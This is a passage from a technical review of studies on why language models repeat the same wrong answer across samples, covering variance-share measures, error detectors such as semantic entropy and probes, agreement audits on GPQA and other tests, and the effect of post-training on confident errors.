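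If the model is wrong eight times and right once, the average is the wrong answer. The total error is 24.6, with 21.5 from bias and the same 3.1 as before from variance. Variance's share of the total is 3.1/24.6, or one eighth.

The next table gives the four cases that Graham and colleagues tested. The last column applies the squared-error formula to the same votes.

| Votes (right answer, wrong B, wrong C) | Agreement | Variance share, log-loss | Variance share, squared error |
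|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 1, 0 | 89% | 1.000 | 0.889 |
| 1, 8, 0 | 89% | 0.125 | 0.111 |
| 4, 3, 2 | 44% | 0.997 | 0.578 |
| 3, 3, 3 | 33% | 0.940 | 0.500 |

Log-loss exaggerates the effect, particularly in the last two rows, where it counts near-guessing as almost pure variance. But squared error also gives the model that is usually right a far higher variance share than the one that is usually wrong. The Hot Mess paper reports similar trends with squared error in its data. This offers some reassurance about the arithmetic but does not remove the asymmetry.

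Over a question set, the log-loss share is roughly the number of samples that depart from their question's most common answer, divided by the number of wrong samples. This share can rise as a model improves. Suppose a small model answers 100 questions ten times each. It gets 60 of them right in eight samples out of ten and gives a unanimous wrong answer to the other 40. That makes 120 departures and 520 wrong samples, for a share of 0.23. A larger model gets 90 questions right in nine samples out of ten and is unanimously wrong on the other 10. It has 90 departures and 190 wrong samples, for a share of 0.47. The larger model changes its answer less often, but its variance share is about twice as high because it makes fewer unanimous errors.

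Graham and colleagues re-analysed the Hot Mess data with four other measures: the entropy of the answers, how often two samples disagree, how often a sample differs from the most common answer, and how often a model misses a question it usually gets right. All four fell from the smallest to the largest model in the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, on both GPQA and the hardest fifth of MMLU. The larger models answered more consistently, including on the questions where the variance share rose in two of the three families.

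This is strong evidence against the idea that the size results show larger models behaving more erratically, but it doesn't show that their errors became more systematic. The first three measures ignore the answer key, so they fall whenever a model settles on right answers, even if its wrong answers stay just as varied. The fourth leaves out every question the model usually gets wrong, which is where confident errors are. To learn how the errors change, we would need to measure agreement on just those questions. Other studies come closer. *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026) reports that wrong answers become more concentrated on particular options as models grow, and Tan and colleagues found that inconsistent errors became rarer with size but self-consistent errors did not.

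The reasoning-length result holds up better. When the longer and shorter halves of a question's samples are equally accurate, they have about the same total error, so a higher variance share in the longer half must come from more scatter. The re-measurement's formulas also apply to single-letter answers, the format used for the size comparisons in the three open families. The main results for the commercial models used a probability for each option, which lets a single sample reflect doubt and avoids most of the artificial zeros.

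The paper's team replied in February, eight months before the re-measurement, and did not address how log-loss behaves. Their defence that the share describes only the make-up of errors answers part of the criticism, because nearly half of the larger model's wrong samples in the invented example are lapses on questions it usually gets right. The defence does not cover the even three-way split, where the score of 0.940 comes largely from replacing zero with 10⁻¹². Replacing it with 0.01 would give the same nine votes a score of about 0.64.

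Graham and colleagues propose measuring contradictions directly. They wrote 175 short questions that have a clear reading and are either high-stakes or have an obviously desirable answer. They sampled each model 20 times per question, and a judge model, Claude Opus 4.8, sorted the answers into positions that no single agent could sincerely hold at the same time. The score was the entropy over those positions. Sixteen OpenAI and Anthropic models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Fable 5, averaged only 0.06 nats. For each model, all 20 answers fell under the same position on 71 to 94 percent of the questions.

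Versions of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on narrow material scored much worse. One trained to write insecure code averaged 0.89 nats and, when asked 20 times who it was, gave five incompatible identities, while the ordinary GPT-4.1 gave the same one every time. Some of the difference may reflect lost ability, since the insecure-code model's score on a test of school mathematics also fell from 94 to 78 percent. Graham and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of questions may favour models whose developers trained them towards the same clear-cut answers. Their score also has no bias term, so a model that gave the same harmful advice 20 times would get zero, the best possible score.

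### From a set of errors to a single one

With squared error, the variance share for a question set is the fraction of the error that would disappear if we replaced each answer with the average of a very large number of samples. That average is a list of probabilities, so reducing the error doesn't necessarily make the top answer right. In the case where the wrong answer has probability 0.9, averaging reduces the error from 1.80 to 1.62, but the wrong answer is still the most probable. A majority vote would raise the error to almost 2.

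The variance share is also hard to interpret without the bias and variance themselves. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026), a study of how well models estimate the judgements of groups of people, found that variance fell about tenfold after post-training, while bias generally rose. From the variance share alone, a reader could tell that the errors had become more systematic, but not whether the estimates had become better or worse overall.

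Variance can make up the same share of total error in models that make very different errors. If a model guesses evenly among four options on every question, this share is 0.5 under squared error. A second model makes confident errors on two questions, giving the same wrong answer in every sample, and is right nine times in ten on 25 others. Its total error is 2 × 2 + 25 × 0.2 = 9 and its variance is 25 × 0.18 = 4.5, so its share is also 0.5.

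With ten samples per question, the second model would produce about 45 wrong answers, 20 from the two questions it always gets wrong and 25 from the others. We can't use the share of 0.5 to tell which group a particular wrong answer belongs to, but we can use the other nine samples for that question.

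## How common repeated errors are and how detectors fare on them

Researchers count confident errors by resampling the questions a model got wrong and deciding how much agreement is enough. Tan and colleagues used nearly the strictest possible rule, which requires all 15 samples to have the same meaning as the wrong greedy answer. They counted any other error as inconsistent. They drew the samples at temperature 0.5 without discarding unlikely tokens, then tested the 16 answers in pairs for mutual entailment. A second model, Llama 3.1 70B, graded each greedy answer against the reference answer. The team checked 300 of these grades by hand and disagreed with one. They excluded refusals.

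Sixteen answers make 120 pairs, so mistakes in the entailment test will tend to make self-consistent errors look rarer than they are.

The team applied the rule to nine instruction-tuned models from 2024: five Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and four Llama models with 1 to 70 billion. The questions came from SciQ and TriviaQA. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of the larger models' mistakes.

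But Tan and colleagues compared totals and did not track individual questions. The total would also stay level if larger models corrected many of the small models' repeated errors but made about as many new ones on other questions.

### How the threshold changes the count

If a wrong answer has probability 0.9 at the sampling temperature, all 15 samples will give it 21 percent of the time, and at least 12 will give it 94 percent of the time. At probability 0.8, the figures are 4 and 65 percent. A rule that requires 80 percent agreement can therefore classify several times as many errors as confident as a rule that requires unanimity, if many of a model's errors have probabilities in this range.

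In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each finance question in its original form and in three altered forms, such as paraphrases, translations or versions with the options reordered. Their consistency score therefore measures how stable an answer is across these versions, not across repeats of the identical question. The models were wrong in 2,014 of 23,170 cases. About 58 percent of these errors counted as consistent at a threshold of 1.0, 60 percent at 0.8 and about 83 percent at 0.5.

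With only four answers per case, one differing answer pulls an entropy-based score well below 0.8, so thresholds of 0.8 and 1.0 pick out nearly the same errors. The small change between the higher thresholds is therefore weak support for Zhang and colleagues' inference that few errors are borderline. Their paper also reports that 77.7 percent of the errors above 0.8 were identical in every variant, which is hard to reconcile with almost all of them having a perfect score.

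*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead used token probability, counting wrong answers whose tokens had an average probability of at least 0.95. These made up between 5 and 16 percent of all errors in five instruction-tuned models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Post-training increased such errors at least tenfold. The team then drew ten more answers to each of those questions at temperature 0.7, and 68.4 percent of the errors came back identical every time.

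An average probability of 0.95 per token gives a ten-token answer a probability of only about 0.6, which helps explain why almost a third of such errors varied. The team used nucleus sampling at 0.9, which raised the 68.4 percent figure because it can remove every alternative to a leading token.

### Detectors on each kind of error

Tan and colleagues compared detectors on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and 14B, and a 12B Mistral model. For each model and question set, they built two tests with the same number of errors, one in which all the errors were self-consistent and one in which all were inconsistent. They tested semantic entropy, token probability, P(True) and probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict from a model's internal states whether its answer is right. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the eight combinations of model and question set.

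| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 | 0.42 |
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 | 0.19 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 | 0.12 |
| Probe trained on the other question set | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 | 0.14 |
| Probe trained on the same question set | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 | 0.10 |

The drop in semantic entropy's performance is partly built into the test. The team selected the self-consistent errors because their samples agreed, then scored them with a measure of disagreement among samples. Errors with the lowest possible entropy can at best tie with right answers, so the AUROC is half the share of right answers whose samples also agree. An AUROC of 0.46 would result if 92 percent of the right answers had unanimous samples. The few values just above 0.5 are possible because the entropy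 formula can also use token probabilities, and because new samples may differ from the ones used to select the errors.

Selection also inflates semantic entropy's scores on the inconsistent errors, because the team chose only errors with some spread in the sampled answers. We can't infer from either range how well the method would work on a natural mixture of errors. The average of 0.79 that Farquhar and colleagues measured on all errors is a better guide, although the mixture will differ between models.

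The drops for P(True) and the probes are more informative, because the team used neither score to sort the errors. Self-consistent errors evidently resemble right answers in other ways besides their lack of spread, including in the model's internal states. Token probability is partly tied to the sorting, since an answer that appears in all 15 samples must be fairly probable. Adding a probe on a second model's internal states recovered some of the lost accuracy.

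Huang and colleagues report an even broader failure. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 on base models but only 0.51 on the instruction-tuned versions, well below what Farquhar and colleagues found for chat models of similar size. The result may not carry over to other tests, because many of Huang and colleagues' questions concerned obscure people and things, and their token cut-off removed some of the variation between samples.

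Some evidence also favours sampling. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) audited a language model that Apple runs on its devices, whose stated confidence averaged about 99 percent. Agreement across five samples beat the best signal from a single answer by 0.19 in AUROC on trivia and by 0.11 on school arithmetic. Sampling can therefore catch errors that seem confident in one reply but change in the next.

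### The agreement audit

The largest direct test of agreement as a sign of correctness is *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, July 2026). It analysed 265,000 samples that 53 members of a graduate computer science course ("runners") had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, which date from April 2025 and don't reason at length before answering. The questions came from the hardest part of GPQA, which has four options per question, and from AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Each runner drew 50 answers per question at temperature 1 and compared either the small nano model with the larger mini, mini with and without step-by-step reasoning, or mini with the full GPT-4.1.

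Ding calculated the rank correlation between agreement and whether the most common answer was right, where 0 would mean agreement was a useless guide and a value near 1 an excellent one. The correlation was positive in all twelve combinations of model, prompt and test, but ranged only from 0.20 to 0.59. The lowest value came from the full GPT-4.1 on GPQA, where mini had 0.35. The full model's answers agreed more, at 89 percent on average against 82 for mini, but its most common answer was right slightly less often, at 48 percent against 52.

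The next table shows the GPQA results for answers with at least 80 percent agreement. The last column follows from the other two and each model's overall error rate.

| Model | Questions with 80% agreement or more | Wrong among these | Share of all the model's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 50% | 50% | 42% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, compared with nano | 67% | 43% | 59% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, compared with GPT-4.1 | 62% | 36% | 47% |
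| GPT-4.1 | 77% | 48% | 71% |

A system that accepted GPT-4.1's answer whenever its samples agreed this strongly would be wrong almost half the time. High-agreement errors also made up a larger share of the bigger model's errors in both comparisons. This fits the trend Tan and colleagues found in a different model family and on much harder questions. Step-by-step reasoning had the opposite effect on mini, lowering the error rate among high-agreement answers from 39 percent to 28 percent.

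Stated confidence and P(True) did no better than agreement at predicting whether mini was correct. On 50 GPQA questions, the correlation with correctness was 0.31 for agreement, 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True), but the margins of error were too wide to rank the three.

The audit's runners wrote their own prompts and may have shared code, and nobody recorded which versions of the models they used. Because of these weaknesses, Ding repeated the main comparison with fixed versions on 48 questions and 20 samples each. GPT-4.1's answers again agreed with each other more than mini's did (89 percent against 82), although both models were right on 48 percent of the questions.

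Agreement between samples can be just as misleading for smaller models on GPQA. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) drew 64 samples at temperature 0.7 for each of GPQA's 198 hardest questions. Where at least three quarters of the samples agreed, the most common answer was right 52.5 percent of the time for Qwen2.5 7B and 28.6 percent for Llama 3 8B. Llama's accuracy was slightly lower on these questions than on those where its samples agreed least. But Llama 3 8B scored barely above chance on the whole test and reached this level of agreement on only 35 questions, so its result mostly reflects a model that was close to guessing.

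### Recurrence, option order and faulty keys

Because several runners sampled the same questions, Ding could check whether confident errors recurred under another runner's prompt. For the full GPT-4.1, 28 percent of GPQA questions produced a high-agreement error for every runner who tried them, and 50 percent did so for at least one. Counting each runner's result on each question separately gives about 37 percent. All three figures use the same samples and the same 80 percent threshold. On average, only two or three runners tried each question under each condition, so more runners would probably have widened the gap between 28 and 50 percent.

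A model can also repeat the same letter in every sample of a multiple-choice question because of the option's position, without being committed to the answer it contains. To test this, Ding put the options of 48 GPQA questions in two new random orders and drew 50 more samples for each order. Mini's accuracy fell from 50 to 29 percent and GPT-4.1's from 46 to 39, though the drops are uncertain with so few questions. Mini chose the same content in every order on only 35 percent of the questions, and GPT-4.1 on 56 percent. Both models chose option D about 15 percent of the time, whatever it contained.

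This weakness seems smaller in reasoning models, at least on easier questions. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) shuffled the options in 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test. GPT-5 went from right to wrong on three and from wrong to right on two.

When a model knows the right answer but the answer key is wrong, the result looks like a confident error. Ding found a GPQA question on which models consistently contradicted the listed answer, and warns that a minority of items may be ambiguous or mislabelled. Tests with images may have a similar problem. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) found that on 134 of the 1,500 questions in MMStar, every usable answer from three models was the same option and contradicted the key. Some of these keys may be wrong, but agreement between models can't prove it. When two of the models were both wrong,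 they picked the same wrong option in 64 to 74 percent of cases, compared with about 27 percent when questions were paired at random.

Ding also found shared errors in a small check on three Claude models. Ding sampled ten answers to each of 48 GPQA questions, and high-agreement answers were wrong 43 percent of the time for Haiku 4.5, 20 percent for Sonnet 4.6 and 36 percent for Opus 4.7. Opus is the most capable of the three, and its samples agreed most often, but it was right less often than Sonnet. The same pattern appeared with GPT-4.1 and mini. Ding could not control the temperature or stop the Claude models from reasoning internally, so the percentages are not directly comparable with those for GPT-4.1.

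Ding found that GPT-4.1 and Haiku were both wrong on 15 questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them. GPT-4.1 and Sonnet chose the same wrong option on 10 of the 14 questions they both missed, and GPT-4.1 and Opus did so on 6 of 12. The overlaps with Haiku and Sonnet were well above what each model's preferred options would produce by chance, but the overlap with Opus may be a coincidence. Tan and colleagues found much less overlap. Only 9.6 percent of Qwen2.5 14B's self-consistent errors were also self-consistent errors for Llama 3.1 70B. The two results are compatible because Ding looked only at questions that both models got wrong, while Llama may have correctly answered many of the questions Qwen got wrong.

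### Measurements on newer models

For *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 the same 100 TriviaQA questions in September 2026. They compared each answer with three further samples, drawn at temperature 0.8 for DeepSeek and at the provider's setting for Sonnet. All three samples agreed with the wrong answer in four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight.

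These counts are so small that four out of nine is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 14 to 79 percent, and two out of eight with 3 to 65 percent. Three supporting samples are also a weak test, since a wrong answer that the model gives with probability 0.8 would appear in all three about half the time. These models do make unanimous errors on ordinary trivia, but the results give little idea of how often.

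The check is more useful as a warning about answer keys. Meyer and colleagues inspected every apparent error and found that four of DeepSeek's 14 and three of Sonnet's 12 were correct answers that the automatic grading had marked wrong. For example, the key listed ten Grand Slam titles for the tennis player Jimmy Connors, but the model's answer of eight was right. They also dropped a question on the origin of French fries as disputed. Together, these changes removed about a third of the apparent errors. On the corrected data, agreement had AUROCs of 0.77 for DeepSeek and 0.79 for Sonnet, while the models' stated confidence had AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.94. Stated confidence did much better here than in Ding's test on GPQA, so the ranking of the detectors can change with the model and the difficulty of the questions.

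In *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), models answered each of 93 questions about legal documents twelve times. Claude Sonnet 5 gave the same answer all twelve times on 76 questions and was wrong on 6 of them. Gemini 3.5 Flash did so on 77 and was wrong on 11. These repeated errors make up 42 percent of Sonnet's wrong answers (72 of 171) and 61 percent of Gemini's.

Reports of repeated errors use two different rates, and the next table shows both. One is how often an answer is wrong when the samples agree on it, which matters to someone deciding whether to trust that answer. The other is the share of a model's errors that repeat across samples, and sampling will miss these errors.

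| Model and test | Rule for agreement | Agreeing answers that are wrong | Errors that agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, GPQA (Ding) | 80% of 50 samples | 48% | 71% |
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, finance (Zhang and colleagues) | score of 0.8 over four wordings | 6% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, legal documents (*Same Scores, Different Decisions*) | 12 of 12 answers | 14% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, legal documents (*Same Scores, Different Decisions*) | 12 of 12 answers | 8% | 42% |

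The first rate varies eightfold, largely because the tests differ in difficulty. The second varies much less, even though the rules differ. On the finance questions, agreement was useful on average, since 34 percent of the inconsistent answers were wrong, compared with 6 percent of the consistent ones. But a reviewer who checked only the inconsistent answers would miss 60 percent of the errors.

On medical questions, the share of unanimous answers that are wrong depends strongly on difficulty. In *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), when eight candidates agreed from the start on three medical tests, 13 to 22 percent of their answers were wrong. On MedXpertQA, a set written to challenge specialists, the candidates agreed on 29 percent of the questions, and 79 percent of those answers were wrong.

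Models also repeat some errors when the answer options are reordered. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (October 2026) tested models that choose from a list of options, presenting each of 1,700 questions eight times with the options reordered. Two versions of a model called Jev chose the same answer every time on 58 to 59 percent of the questions, and 37 to 38 percent of those answers were wrong. Across twelve models, the share of all questions on which a model gave the same wrong answer every time ranged from 12 to 27 percent. Since the options moved, a preference for a particular position can't explain these errors.

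Most of GPT-5's first-answer errors on a set of law school questions were lapses. Ku drew five answers to each of the 1,037 questions. GPT-5's first answer was wrong on about 28, and a majority vote corrected 18 of these without making any right answer wrong. Ku writes that when a leading model gets a question wrong, it typically gives the same wrong answer all five times, but this can apply only to the ten or so errors that remained after the vote.

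Reasoning appears to reduce the number of errors while making the remaining ones more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested this by switching reasoning on and off in Qwen3 8B and 32B, which leaves the models unchanged. In each mode, each model answered every question in five mathematics, science and general-knowledge tests eight times at temperature 0.6. Althoubi then measured how often two wrong answers to the same question matched.

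With reasoning on, wrong answers matched more often in all ten comparisons, though several of the differences were small enough to be chance on their own. For the 32B model, the chance of a match rose from 0.61 to 0.74 on GPQA and from 0.30 to 0.49 on a set of competition mathematics problems. Nine of the comparisons had enough questions that both versions got wrong at least twice, and matches were also more common on those shared questions in all nine. The increase is therefore not explained by the reasoning version's remaining errors being on harder questions.

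At the same time, the average share of questions on which fewer than half the answers were right fell from 37 to 14 percent. Agreement remained a fairly good detector overall. On the four tests other than the competition problems, its AUROC was 0.83 with reasoning and 0.89 without for the 32B model, and 0.81 with reasoning and 0.87 without for the 8B model.

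## Why a model gives the same wrong answer every time

Ten identical wrong answers show that one answer holds most of a model's probability under a particular prompt and temperature, but not why. A model that dates an event to 1904 ten times may have learned the date from a bad source, or it may give 1904 for one wording of the question and 1903 for another. It may be working from a passage that leaves out the fact it needs. Its training may have concentrated probability on one answer without making that answer more likely to be right. In a multiple-choice test, it may just favour whichever option is in a certain position.

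These causes need different remedies, since rewording a question can't supply a missing fact. They can also act together, as when a model lacks a fact because of its training data and repeats one particular guess because of later training.

### Errors on questions the model can answer

Models sometimes give a confident wrong answer to a question they answer correctly under another prompt. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) looked for such errors in open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. *HACK*, a later study by some of the same researchers, used the same method as the basis for a scheme for classifying errors.

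*HACK* first tests what a model knows. It shows the model three sample questions with answers, then asks the real question six times, once with greedy decoding and five times at temperature 0.5. It counts the answer as known if all six responses match the reference answer exactly, and as unknown if none does. It sets aside questions with only some matches, which made up only 3 to 5 percent. Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each knew about two thirds of the answers on TriviaQA and about a third on Natural Questions, a set of web searches.

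In the second step, the researchers ask the known questions again under different prompts. Some prompts tell the model to be accurate, and others imitate a nervous user. One, written with deliberate spelling mistakes, describes two students, Alice and Bob, who only need to pass a test. The models got 3 to 14 percent of the known questions wrong under these prompts. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, had named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but it answered "Arctic fox" when the prompt asked for truthful and meticulously accurate responses.

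The third step is to score how certain the model was of its wrong answer. The teams used three scores: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap in probability between the two most likely first tokens, and semantic entropy. For each score, they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones in a set with equal numbers of both.

*HACK* combines knowledge and certainty into four classes of error.

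| | High certainty | Low certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Model can produce the right answer | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
| Model can't produce the right answer | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

The names can mislead. An error counts as an "uninformed guess" when the model never gives the right date, whether it firmly learned a false date from its training data or learned nothing about the date and always gives the same plausible year. Repeated sampling can't distinguish these two cases either.

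*HACK* reports that models were highly certain in 9 to 43 percent of the errors they made despite knowing the answer, depending on the model, the question set and the certainty score. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* had earlier reported a range of 10 to 40 percent for the same kind of error, using only the student prompt and one written in a child's voice. Errors that models make despite knowing the answer are a small part of all their errors.

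Mistral 7B had the knowledge to answer 31 percent of the questions in Natural Questions, but it got about 9 percent of those wrong under realistic prompts. About 40 percent of these errors were confident by the token-probability score, or roughly 1 percent of all the questions. By comparison, Mistral failed to produce the right answer in any of six attempts on 64 percent of the questions. Simhi and colleagues left confident errors made without knowledge to future work, so the ranges don't show whether most confident errors occur with or without it.

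Semantic entropy is the only one of the three scores that measures spread. By that score, 11 percent of the base Mistral model's errors on known trivia questions were certain, and 20 percent on Natural Questions. For the instruction-tuned version, the shares were 23 and 31 percent. Simhi and colleagues found that Gemma 2 27B was at least as certain of its errors as the smaller 9B version.

The high-certainty errors were partly stable when the prompt changed. *HACK* compared the sets of certain errors that different realistic prompts produced on Natural Questions. When certainty was measured by semantic entropy, two such sets shared 13 to 27 percent of their combined questions, compared with 4 to 10 percent for randomly chosen errors. This overlap is well above chance, but most of the questions appeared in only one of the two sets. Every one of these questions had also been answered correctly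 six times out of six under the original prompt. Low spread therefore depends on both the model and the prompt, and an answer that never changes under one wording may change under another.

### Testing for knowledge by steering

The six-answer test measures what a model says, so *HACK* looked for evidence of knowledge inside the models using steering, which alters a model's internal state while it generates an answer. The paper took the difference between the average internal state for right answers and the average for wrong answers, then added a multiple of that difference to the 48 attention heads (components that move information between tokens) where right and wrong answers were easiest to tell apart. Steering supplies no new facts, so it should help mainly when the model already holds the right answer.

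Steering corrected up to 22 percent of the errors on known questions and under 8 percent of those on unknown ones. The gap appeared in all three models and with every type of prompt, which supports dividing the questions into known and unknown.

The check is less useful for judging a single error. Steering failed to correct about four in five of the errors on known questions, so its failure doesn't show that a model lacks the answer. The gap may also have a simpler explanation. A model gives the right answer to a known question under the original prompt, so almost anything that disturbs the effect of the new prompt might bring that answer back. The successes on unknown questions may come from facts that the six-answer test missed, since *HACK* notes that a model can encode a fact and still never produce it.

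Another limit is that the researchers wrote the prompts to produce errors. Human raters judged a sample of the realistic prompts to be neutral, but errors in ordinary use may have other triggers. The study does show that some errors with low spread occur because the model fails to use knowledge it has. Simhi and colleagues found that refusing to answer when certainty is low misses many of these errors, and that the sampling-based version missed the most. *HACK* proposes a separate measure, the CM-Score, for how well an intervention handles such errors.

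### Errors caused by a missing definition

A model can also repeat an error because the text it is given lacks information that rewording cannot add. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) studied documents that give familiar words a special meaning. In one distribution contract, "Trademarks" means only the names listed in an exhibit. Another clause requires the distributor to report unauthorised use of the Trademarks, but nothing in that clause suggests the word has a narrow meaning. Asked whether the distributor must report a similar name that is not on the list, GPT-5.6-terra answered wrongly when given only the clause and correctly when also given the definition.

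For a controlled test, the researchers invented a vocabulary for a trading desk and a restaurant group. It included common words with new meanings, made-up words, and ordinary words with their usual meanings. A model then wrote four-option multiple-choice questions about how the terms were used.

Without the definitions, DeepSeek V4 Flash's error rate was 44 percent on questions about redefined words, 25 percent on made-up words and 15 percent on ordinary words. GPT-6 Astra's error rates were lower but in the same order, at 37, 13 and 4 percent. This order suggests that the models fell back on a word's usual meaning when it had one. If unfamiliarity were the main cause, the made-up words should have produced the most errors. DeepSeek also got wrong 78 percent of the questions that GPT-6 Astra got wrong, compared with the 29 percent we would expect if their errors were unrelated.

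To measure repetition, Wu and Xiao took one greedy answer from DeepSeek V4 Flash for each of 761 questions, then ten samples at temperature 1. The greedy answer was wrong on 229 questions. On 93 of these, or 41 percent, all ten samples repeated the same wrong answer. The share was 44 percent for redefined words, 30 percent for made-up words and 33 percent for ordinary ones. A majority vote among the ten samples was still wrong on 142 of the 229.

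On another 61 of the 229 questions, all ten samples gave the right answer even though the greedy answer was wrong. If the greedy answer were just a single letter, that letter would be at least as probable as any other. The right letter would then have a probability of at most one half, and it would fill all ten samples less than once in a thousand tries. The greedy and sampled answers must have differed in some other way, perhaps because the model wrote something before choosing a letter. In 40 percent of the greedy errors with unanimous samples, then, the samples did not repeat the error.

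Disagreement among the ten samples gave little warning of these errors. On the 456 questions that the researchers used to test detectors, its AUROC was 0.62 overall and 0.56 for redefined words. The AUROC was only slightly higher for made-up words (0.64) and ordinary ones (0.60), and the margins of error overlap. The AUROC of stated confidence varied more with the type of word, from 0.72 for made-up words to 0.46 for redefined ones. Redefined words look familiar, so they lack the clue that an unfamiliar word gives that a definition is missing.

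### What a definition repairs

The researchers then gave DeepSeek V4 Flash three kinds of help with the 761 questions: the definition from the source, a short explanation a model had written from the source, and an explanation DeepSeek wrote itself without seeing the source.

| Help given | Accuracy | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | – | – |
| Source definition | 97% | 209 | 6 |
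| Explanation written from the source | 95% | 196 | 6 |
| DeepSeek's own explanation | 71% | 86 | 79 |

DeepSeek's own explanation changed many answers but hardly improved the total score. It corrected 86 errors, about as many as a majority vote did, so many of those corrections may reflect ordinary variation between runs. The source definition corrected 91 percent of the errors, which is strong evidence that missing information caused most of those errors.

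A definition may give the answer away by sharing words with the correct option, so Wu and Xiao repeated the comparison on 180 questions where a simple check of overlapping words didn't single out any option. Accuracy rose from 62 to 91 percent with the source definition and fell to 54 percent with the model's own explanation. The definition's advantage therefore doesn't depend on obvious word overlap, though subtler clues may remain.

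Definitions helped less in real contracts. On 1,500 contract questions, they raised GPT-5.6-terra's accuracy from 79 to 84 percent, correcting 163 of its 320 errors but making 83 right answers wrong. Some definitions refer to other parts of the document, including a redacted exhibit. How the questions were written also matters. On a separate set of 671 questions about the defined terms, the original wording raised accuracy from 77 to 98 percent.

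Faulty answer keys may account for some of the remaining errors, because models drafted both the questions and the keys. One of the researchers reviewed 27 questions, most of them chosen because two checking models had disagreed about them, and found that 14 were invalid or lacked enough support in the source. Removing those 14 left the count of repeated errors at 93 of 229, but nobody has checked most of the other keys. The keys for the synthetic questions, which use invented vocabulary, are better supported than those for the contract questions. Both checking models agreed with the key on 18 of 20 randomly selected synthetic questions, compared with 13 of 20 contract questions.

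This kind of error matters for systems that search a long document and show the model only a few passages. In Wu and Xiao's contract searches, the retrieved passages included the relevant definition only 29 to 44 percent of the time. Sampling the model ten times with the same passages can't reveal what the search left out.

### How post-training concentrates answers

A model that doesn't know a date could give a different year each time, so missing knowledge alone doesn't explain why it repeats the same wrong one. Huang and colleagues argue that post-training (the instruction tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pretraining) replaces much of this variation with consistent answers.

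Researchers compared five base models with their post-trained versions on 22,267 trivia questions, more than half of them about people and things that varied widely in popularity. They counted an error as high-confidence if its average token probability was at least 0.95, regardless of whether repeated samples agreed. After post-training, the number of these errors rose tenfold in Mistral Nemo 12B, from 56 to 560, and about 35-fold in Qwen3 8B, from 50 to 1,768.

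Post-training also produced more right answers above the threshold, so part of the rise in high-confidence errors reflects a general increase in token probabilities. But the errors increased faster than the right answers. Based on the study's counts, about 3 to 4 percent of the base models' high-confidence answers were wrong, compared with 11 to 26 percent for the post-trained versions. A probability of 0.95 was therefore much weaker evidence of a right answer after post-training.

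The share of high-confidence errors that repeat in all ten samples falls sharply as temperature rises. It was about 68 percent at temperature 0.7. For Mistral 7B, it was 94 percent at temperature 0.2 and 44 percent at temperature 1, and for Qwen3 8B, it was 96 and 50 percent. A rule that requires ten matching samples would therefore not count about half of these errors as confident at temperature 1. Raising the temperature rarely produced the right answer, which appeared in only 12 percent of Mistral's samples at temperature 1.

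Post-training sharpened right and wrong answers alike, which helps explain the fall in semantic entropy's AUROC from 0.78 to 0.51.

### Training or chat format?

Post-trained models normally receive questions inside a chat template, fixed text that marks where the user's message and the model's reply begin. The template itself might make a model answer more firmly. To test this, Huang and colleagues also gave the post-trained models questions in a plain question-and-answer format. The table shows the number of high-confidence errors on the 22,267 questions.

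| Model | Base version | Post-trained, chat template | Post-trained, plain format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
| Qwen3 8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

Even in the plain format, the post-trained models made 4 to 14 times as many of these errors as the base models, so the template can't explain the whole increase. The team concludes that changes to the models' weights account for most of it, but their counts don't support this for every model. In the plain format, about half of the increase remained for Mistral, a third for Qwen and a seventh for Llama. The rest appeared only with the template. The plain format also included two worked examples for the base models but none for the post-trained models.

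The size of the effect is also uncertain because Qwen3 8B's high-confidence errors increase 35-fold in the study's main comparison but only 10-fold in this one. All the comparisons show a large increase, but the multiples are unreliable.

The researchers also counted high-confidence errors in the published versions of Tülu 3 from successive stages of training. The base model, Llama 3.1 8B, made 63. The count rose to 258 after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. It rose to 621 after preference tuning, which teaches the model to favour one answer over another, and to 852 after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The answers stayed about three tokens long throughout, so changes in length can't explain the rise. This is the study's best evidence that every stage contributes, though it comes from a single training recipe.

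### Where the confidence appears

Huang and colleagues applied the logit lens to high-confidence answers from Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B. This method converts the internal state at each of a model's layers into scores for the possible next tokens, as if that layer were the last.

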